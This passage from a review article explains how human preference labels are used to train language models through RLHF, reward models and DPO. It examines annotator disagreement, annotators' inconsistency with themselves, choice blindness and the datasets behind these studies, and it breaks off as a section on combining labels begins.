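# Fairness, robustness and trustworthiness of language models trained on subjective human preference labels

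## How human comparisons are used to train language models

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Developers first train it to predict the words of a vast collection of documents. The resulting model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, mentions a model that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually come in lists. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn such a model into an assistant.

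Much of post-training has relied on people reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and the person who makes it, usually for pay, is an annotator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a broad range of written instructions and produced InstructGPT, which followed them more reliably than GPT-3 did.

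The labels are subjective. Two annotators often pick different answers, and the same annotator may pick differently a week later. Some of these differences are mistakes and others reflect taste or conviction, but the training procedure receives them all in the same form. How training handles these differences affects which people the model serves well and how truthful and stable it is.

### One prompt, two poems

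In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". As an example, he asked two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in tidy rhymed couplets, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's three seconds of memory. No program can check which is better, but most people can choose between them more easily than they could write a third.

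*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate good example answers by raising the probability it gives to each of their words. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers for annotators to compare. The order can vary. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used the annotators' preferred answers as the examples to imitate, so in its experiments the labels already influenced the model during fine-tuning.

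The annotator now sees both poems. Some interfaces allow a tie and others force a choice. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, nearly everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A strong preference for poem A and a slight one are therefore recorded the same way.

#### The reward model

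Developers cannot ask a person about every poem the model will write during training, so they train a reward model to stand in for the annotators. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number for any answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

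The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B, given the prompt $x$. The score of answer A is $r(x,A)$, and $e$ is the constant of about 2.718. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Say the reward model gives poem A a score of 1.2 and poem B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that people choose A 69% of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

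The scores come from fitting the formula to the labels. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labels, $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\phi$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward model. If the annotator chose poem A, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the annotator chose poem B, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, and training moves the two scores closer together and, if B keeps winning, raises B's score above A's.

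If 69 of 100 labels on this pair favor A and 31 favor B, a gap of 0.8 fits almost perfectly. It fits equally well whether 69 people always prefer A and 31 always prefer B, or all 100 people each choose A about 69% of the time, so the formula can't represent the difference.

#### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the next phase the language model, now called the policy, writes new goldfish poems, and the reward model scores them. Poems A and B themselves have dropped out; the annotator's choice acts only through the scores it helped to set. The aim is

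$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages over the policy's answers the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become since the start, and $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. Developers usually pursue this aim with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

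Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was trained on, so a policy whose answers differ enough from those will produce some that score higher than they deserve. Without the penalty, the policy may also repeat a single high-scoring answer.

The size of $\beta$ affects how much training amplifies a preference. The best possible solution to the problem above multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the two poems, this multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{0.8/\beta}$, which is about 2.2 when $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops short of this solution but moves toward it, so when $\beta$ is small, a 69-to-31 split among annotators can produce a model that almost never writes the poem that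 31% of them preferred.

#### The shortcut

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the ideal solution and solved it for the score instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the answer's gain, the logarithm of how many times likelier the ideal policy makes it than the starting model did, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is far too expensive to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its starting point:

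$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the gain under the policy in training, and the other symbols are as before. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more than the rejected one. Training raises the probability of poem A and lowers that of poem B, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO and much simpler to run. However, DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it cannot distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who are each undecided.

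### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

Many experiments on label quality use the same dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected at Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness comparisons, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so developers have to reverse those labels. The main, "static" part of the dataset holds about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and a later round added 22,000 on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which annotators expressed the weakest preference and treated all the others equally.

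The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that the number and variety of annotators would make up for the lack of stricter checking. But when they picked out the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Most annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers kept annotators on based on the quality and variety of their conversations and never filtered them by how they labelled.

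Bai and colleagues afterwards compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. Choosing at random would give 50%. The sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The remaining 37% is not an error rate, because the researchers' own choices were also opinions about words that nobody had defined.

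A reward model can still learn from such data. On helpfulness, the score gaps of Bai and colleagues' model matched the rates at which annotators chose one reply over another, much as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Li and colleagues, working with about 100,000 of these comparisons, used a reward model with an accuracy of 69%. People often disagree about the same kind of pair, so this accuracy is less weak than it looks.

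### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, the statistic behind the 63%, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each mark 95% of answers "harmless" and 5% "harmful", but never pick the same harmful ones, they agree on 90% of answers despite having no shared idea of harm.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people labelled at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators above would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance, so their kappa is slightly below zero. For the Helpful and Harmless comparison, if both sides picked the first-shown reply half the time, chance agreement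 is 50% and kappa is 0.26.

Kappa is designed for two annotators who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It can also give less weight to smaller disagreements, so that on an eight-point scale, a 1 against a 2 counts less than a 1 against an 8. Alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it is interpreted on the same scale as kappa.

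None of the three statistics shows why people disagreed, so carelessness and deep moral conflict can produce the same alpha. High agreement does not prove that the labels are good either. Bai and colleagues noticed that annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, and annotators who share this preference will agree on false answers.

### Label quality, fairness, robustness and trustworthiness

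Label quality therefore involves more than agreement. Good labels are stable, meaning that the same person would give the same answer if asked again. They also measure what developers intend, which the dead web addresses put in doubt. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture what people like in the short term, which may differ from what serves them in the long run. Finally, good labels come from the people whose views are at stake, a condition that two consistent, careful annotators can fail completely even if they meet the first two.

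Fairness has two meanings in this field, and arguments often switch between them. One concerns whose judgments shape the model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) names "whose human feedback?" as the first problem with RLHF. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, drew on 95 papers to examine, among other things, how researchers collect feedback and from whom. The other meaning concerns whether the finished model serves different users equally well, for example whether a question in a regional dialect gets as good an answer as one in standard English. The breadth of the annotator panel does not determine whether the model serves users equally well, so each kind of fairness needs its own evidence.

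Robustness also has two meanings. A training method is robust to bad labels if some share of mistaken choices barely changes the model it produces. A finished model may be robust to reworded or unfamiliar inputs. Bai and colleagues found a failure of the second kind when they tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. The models strongly preferred a fluent, detailed and subtly wrong reply to one that admitted ignorance. This may be because people had written both replies, while the training data contained only model-written ones. More accurate labels on the model-written replies might not have helped.

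Trustworthiness covers several properties that researchers measure separately. Li and colleagues list truthfulness, toxicity (harmful or offensive language), fairness (freedom from bias), robustness, privacy and machine ethics. They tested truthfulness by counting correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions, and privacy by checking whether a model revealed personal details that a user had just asked it to protect. A model can improve on one property and get worse on another, so a claim that it is "more trustworthy" means little unless it specifies the property.

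### Where human labels still matter

Developers now have several other sources of training signal, including automatic checking. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the final answer with a known one or run tests on the code. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits such verified rewards with much of the success of models that reason at length. *What Broke & Why* notes that flattery does not influence an automatic checker, though the checker can still check the wrong thing.

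Written principles can replace some human labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels on harmlessness with the judgments of a language model guided by a short list of principles, but still used human comparisons for helpfulness. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision where answers cannot be checked automatically, and cites work in which rubrics were better than preferences for teaching models to follow instructions. Rubrics and principles still depend on human judgment, but mostly at an earlier stage, when somebody has to choose the criteria.

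That leaves human preference labels with tone, clarity, taste and tact, the territory of the goldfish poem. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training" alongside synthetic data made from written principles. The companies' own documents mostly bear this out:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes training towards the values in a written constitution. It also reports that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection".
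- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Customers can add their own: Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends the method for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other ways.
- OpenAI's documents are less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that users' preference rates help train the router, the component that decides which model answers a request. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic data, user interactions and material from hired professionals, but not preference labels. The form asks about sources of data rather than methods of training, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

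None of these documents gives the share of training that depends on human labels, and outsiders have few ways to find out. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training. He reports that a typical contract costs around $500,000, that developers discard much of the first batches, and that they normally keep their instructions to annotators private. Few open models are released with both their human preference data and an account of how it was collected, which is one reason researchers keep using a dataset from 2022.

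## Why annotators disagree with one another and with themselves

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between annotators into "noise", which comes from inattention, errors and unclear guidelines, and "signal", which comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. Developers can reduce noise by fixing problems with the task, but if they try to remove signal too, they discard the opinions they wanted to collect.

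The source of a disagreement also affects what could settle it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreements to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), distinguish ambiguous texts from "polyphonic" ones. An ambiguous text lacks information that the reader needs, such as who wrote a comment containing a reclaimed slur. A polyphonic text has a clear meaning, but people still judge it differently. For example, people disagree about whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech because they disagree about whether boomers can be targets of it. Knowing who wrote the comment may settle a disagreement about the slur, but more context does not resolve the one about boomers.

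### Pairs that split the annotators

Researchers need each annotator's own label to study disagreement, but dataset creators often publish only the combined result. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels behind two open datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of the requests in both datasets came from real users.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair scored the helpfulness of both answers from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a gap of one point as slight and a larger gap as significant.

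Zhang and colleagues call the preferences on a pair diverging if annotators favored different answers and at least one annotator had a significant preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements much more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The usual release of HelpSteer2 shows less disagreement because its creators left out the most disputed pairs, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

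The share of diverging pairs depends partly on how many people are asked. If one answer in every pair really is better and each of four annotators independently picks it 90% of the time, all four agree with probability $0.9^4 + 0.1^4$, or about 66%. Mistakes alone would then produce disagreement on about 34% of pairs. The comparison with MultiPref's 39% is rough, because the real annotators could choose ties and the researchers dropped splits in which nobody felt strongly. Still, the rate alone cannot show that people hold different views, so someone has to read the pairs to find out.

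Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
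| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
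| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken content | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree when a request has more than one sensible reading. When one user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Differences in style caused the largest class of disagreements. Asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Earlier research had found that annotators on average favor long answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length, so the average hides the people who prefer short answers.

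In one example of a refusal, the prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer declined and the other called the question fascinating. Refusals were much more common among the disagreements in MultiPref, probably because that dataset includes prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In an example of an error, a model was asked how to find a generator of a group of integers and recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Some annotators will miss such a mistake, and those who notice it may differ over how much it matters.

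Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than errors, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influence more than 75% of them. Their coding of the disagreements supports a weaker claim, because the coders could see the answers but not why the annotators preferred them. When one answer is seven times as long as the other, coders can attribute the disagreement to length even if no annotator cared about it. The coders also examined only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so their results don't show whether length differences are more common in those pairs than in pairs where everyone agreed.

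The coders agreed only moderately. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a true share of 20% could easily come out as 12% or 28%. Still, most of the annotators' disagreements seem unlikely to be mistakes, since a reasonable person could prefer either answer in the database and necklace examples. This matters for training because the reward models the researchers later tested favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

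### The same annotator, asked again

Each annotator in Zhang and colleagues' data labelled a given pair only once, so disagreements between annotators could reflect inconsistency rather than different views. If every member of a panel picks answer A 80% of the time, two members will disagree on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of occasions. One member who answers the same question twice will contradict herself equally often. To show that people's views differ, researchers have to ask the same people again and find that they disagree with one another more than with themselves.

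*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers, which is a reason to worry about annotation interfaces that force a choice.

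A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind, about something they care about. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher. People also decide differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. If choices and ratings also conflict for model answers, asking annotators to choose, as in MultiPref, and asking them to score, as in HelpSteer2, could produce opposite rankings of the same two answers.

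Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences contain some information. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, they consider it defensible to train on that as a weak preference for A, as the Bradley–Terry model would. A non-attitude, however, contains no information about values. When an annotator's answers vary with the wording or the order of presentation, a reward model may learn to respond to those features.

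Some ratings are measurement artifacts, which occur when an annotator misreads or misunderstands the task. Others reflect genuine preferences. A genuine preference predicts what the person does, fits with their related attitudes, and usually stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, though it can vary if it is still unsettled.

#### How often annotators contradict themselves

Few preference datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people rate a model's replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful requests to a model are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that represents each prompt as a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and selected pairs whose similarity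 was above a threshold. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

They report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, and conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than the fault of a few careless people.

Both figures are probably too high. In PRISM, the software matched only the prompts, not the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs more closely, and only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator had rated different replies, which may have deserved different ratings. The 56.4% is also hard to reconcile with the main count, in which 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent. It probably comes from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, for which an appendix gives a figure of 55%.

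The PluriHarms figure of 36.7% rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt should get a higher rating. One of these pairs compares a question about how a school records grades with a question about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. Annotators rated the question about personal details 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected, but the figure still counts an annotator who did so as inconsistent. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, about 29% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points. That is the better estimate of how much rewording matters, though it comes from only three pairs.

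#### The greeting and the reactor

The most direct evidence that annotators disagree with themselves comes from PRISM, where some rated exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with ratings at least 15 points apart. In one, a user wrote "Hello", the model offered its help, and the annotator rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

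The researchers sorted the 44 cases by type:

- They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting and an accurate explanation of geocaching that one annotator rated 89 and 15.
- They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. When a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, the model gave a neutral reply, and the same annotator rated it 87 and 54. It could seem either balanced or evasive.
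- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts. In one, the model merely repeated the user's words and the annotator gave it 47 and 1, presumably having failed to read it properly the first time or the second.
- They counted one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. It concerned a model that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, which the annotator rated 63 and 85.

The greeting shows that a rating can be useless as a guide to what someone values, but the percentages are much weaker evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues collected only inconsistent cases, so 57% is a share of those cases, not of all labels. They classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Greetings failed that test by design, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a generic exchange as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that an unstable preference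 and a missing one can produce identical ratings. Several examples also pair a high rating with one of exactly 50, the midpoint of the scale, which a hurried annotator might choose without thinking.

PluriHarms contains three pairs of equivalent prompts, which can be used to check how wording affects ratings. In one pair, both prompts asked for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor while defeating its safety systems, and one annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

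The averages for each pair are more informative than the extreme case. 22% of annotators rated two questions about finding weaknesses in software more than 30 points apart, but the swings went in both directions and cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% of annotators had gaps that large, but the averages were 80 and 65, so a larger panel would not have removed the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to surface features such as technical terms. Annotators may also have seen a real difference in danger, because one prompt asks for a rapid rise in reactivity and the other for maximum power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

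A survey of 15 people, using prompts adapted from both datasets, adds weak evidence for the same conclusion. Two of them (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to prompts that differed only in wording.

#### Inconsistency and severity

If inconsistent annotators erred equally in both directions, developers could simply collect more labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors lean one way. They sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, using three language models and keeping only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five ratings, they calculated

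$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio is the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme divided by the average variance in random sets of the same size drawn from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The half of the annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

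However, this ratio measures how evenly people rate different prompts on one theme, not whether they would repeat their own ratings, so annotators who put everything harmful near the top of the scale will automatically look consistent. Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about self-harm and five harmless prompts. The strict one gives the self-harm prompts 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the lenient one gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Both give every harmless prompt a 5. The strict annotator's ratio is 0.002 and the lenient annotator's is 0.37, even if both would give exactly the same ratings again next week. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for annotators who use a narrow range on all prompts, but not for those who rate everything harmful near the top.

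The scale's ceiling may therefore explain some of the link between consistency and severity. How much is unknown, and finding out would require repeated ratings of the same prompts.

The flipped verdicts have a similar explanation. The filter removed half of the annotators, and the remaining half was stricter by 13 points. Prompts near the threshold of 50 would also change sides if the panel were chosen for strictness, regardless of consistency. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It gives neither count as a percentage, so it is unclear which comparison the 18.6% describes. The result shows that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on who is in a small panel, but not that the removed annotators had no real views.

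Developers could not have screened out the inconsistent annotators in advance. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio among 97 annotators, although background can affect the ratings themselves. The theme of the prompts explained more of the variation than who the annotator was.

#### Does it average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove these errors by combining more labels, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions, and these lean toward leniency. Their evidence for the leniency is the link with severity, which the ceiling weakens. The reactor prompts are a better example of a difference that averaging would not remove, but they are only one pair.

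One objection is that a statistical model with separate error rates for each annotator and item could account for inconsistent labels. One reply is that such a model would still put a label with no information about values on the same scale as a label that is informative only under one wording of the question. On this view, the first label should be dropped and the second needs a better question, so researchers still have to tell them apart even with the extra parameters.

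Another objection is that the annotators were not paying attention. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with wording and content. They give no figures for the attention checks. The cases they class as measurement artifacts apparently result from inattention, and some of the relationship between inconsistency and content follows from how they defined non-attitudes. Inattention could well explain more of the 44 cases than the four they attribute to it.

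*Position* leaves open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering labels would improve a reward model. The full paper's abstract asserts that much of current practice treats noise as signal, while the more cautious abstract in the conference listing raises this as a question.

Checking whether annotators agree with themselves would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat so that annotators cannot rely on memory of their earlier answer.

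Distress may also change how annotators label. People who spend long periods under stress, such as from reading disturbing material, might start to prefer different answers, and colleagues under the same stress might shift in the same direction. Averaging their labels would not cancel a shared shift. No study has yet tested whether this happens with preference labels.

### Different meanings of "helpful"

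Annotators who share the same values may still disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Asking each annotator the same question repeatedly doesn't expose this difference, because each can apply their own interpretation consistently for months.

Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that a question does not measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. Researchers can detect it by comparing people from different groups who are alike on the trait in question and looking for items they answer differently. They can also interview annotators about how they reach their judgments. If annotators disagree because they have different values, a developer might give them different models, but if they disagree because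 they have different definitions, the developer should rewrite the question.

Companies often give annotators instructions to try to prevent disagreement. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation. They find that developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain. They also find that the practice falls short of survey standards on construct validity, which is whether a question measures the concept it is meant to measure.

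Instructions can raise agreement without making the labels reflect what people want any better, because annotators who follow the same guidelines will agree on the company's definition. Bai and colleagues left the words mostly undefined, which gets closer to the annotators' own opinions. Neither approach shows how much of the disagreement was about values and how much was about what the words mean.

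### Reasons for choices that nobody made

A developer who doubts a label could ask the annotator to explain it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology to test whether such explanations can be trusted. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made, a phenomenon psychologists call choice blindness.

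Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 short exchanges from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, with two possible replies side by side, and picked the better one. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, this was the reply the participant had *rejected*. The new page did not include the other reply or the original labels A and B.

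In 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), the participant's justification did not mention the swap. Of the 50 participants, 39 did not mention any of their four swaps.

When asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, one model reply discussed the planet Venus and its association with the devil, and the participant chose it. The justification page then displayed the other reply, which confused the name with the planet Venus, calling Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply for its specific and accurate information.

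Some of the people counted in the 91% may have noticed the swap without saying so. Two language models coded the justifications, and they counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed reply was not the one they had chosen. Criticizing the reply was not enough. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine described it in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap during the task. Wu also checked which reply each justification matched. Some drew on the swapped reply, others were too vague to trace, and some matched the reply the participant had originally chosen. In these last cases, participants seem to have remembered their choice without recognizing that the page displayed a different reply.

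The experiment gives good reason to distrust written justifications as a check on labels. People can produce a plausible reason for choosing either reply, and Wu found that when annotators didn't notice their choice had been swapped, their justifications were similar in length and took a similar time to those for choices they had actually made. A developer who reads justifications to weed out careless annotators would learn little about why annotators chose the replies they did.

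The swap happened after the choice, when the participant could no longer see both replies, so the result does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone may have had a sound reason for preferring the reply about Venus and then trusted a page that showed the wrong choice. Ordinary annotation software records the original click without swapping it, so the 91% does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong. Wu's separate experiments with deliberately corrupted labels test how wrong labels affect a reward model, not how common they are.

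Wu also argues that choice blindness changes preferences. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people were led to believe they had made a different choice, and their later choices of faces and their voting intentions moved toward it. This would matter if annotators had to defend labels and then judge similar pairs. But Wu's participants did not choose between the same replies a second time, so the experiment cannot show whether their preferences changed.

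In the same study, the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If chance agreement is exactly 50%, that is a kappa of 0.12, lower than the 0.26 for Bai and colleagues' researchers and annotators. The pairs were a selection of short exchanges, so the figure may not hold for the whole dataset. It also combines disagreement between people with each person's inconsistency, and separating the two would have required the same 50 people to choose a second time.

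## How combining labels turns disagreement into a single score

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to the question about gold and silver necklaces. Sixty sincerely prefer the short reply, A, and forty just as sincerely prefer the long one, B. A model trained on these labels can write the short reply 98 times out of 100, even if every step of training works as designed.

### From 60% to 98%

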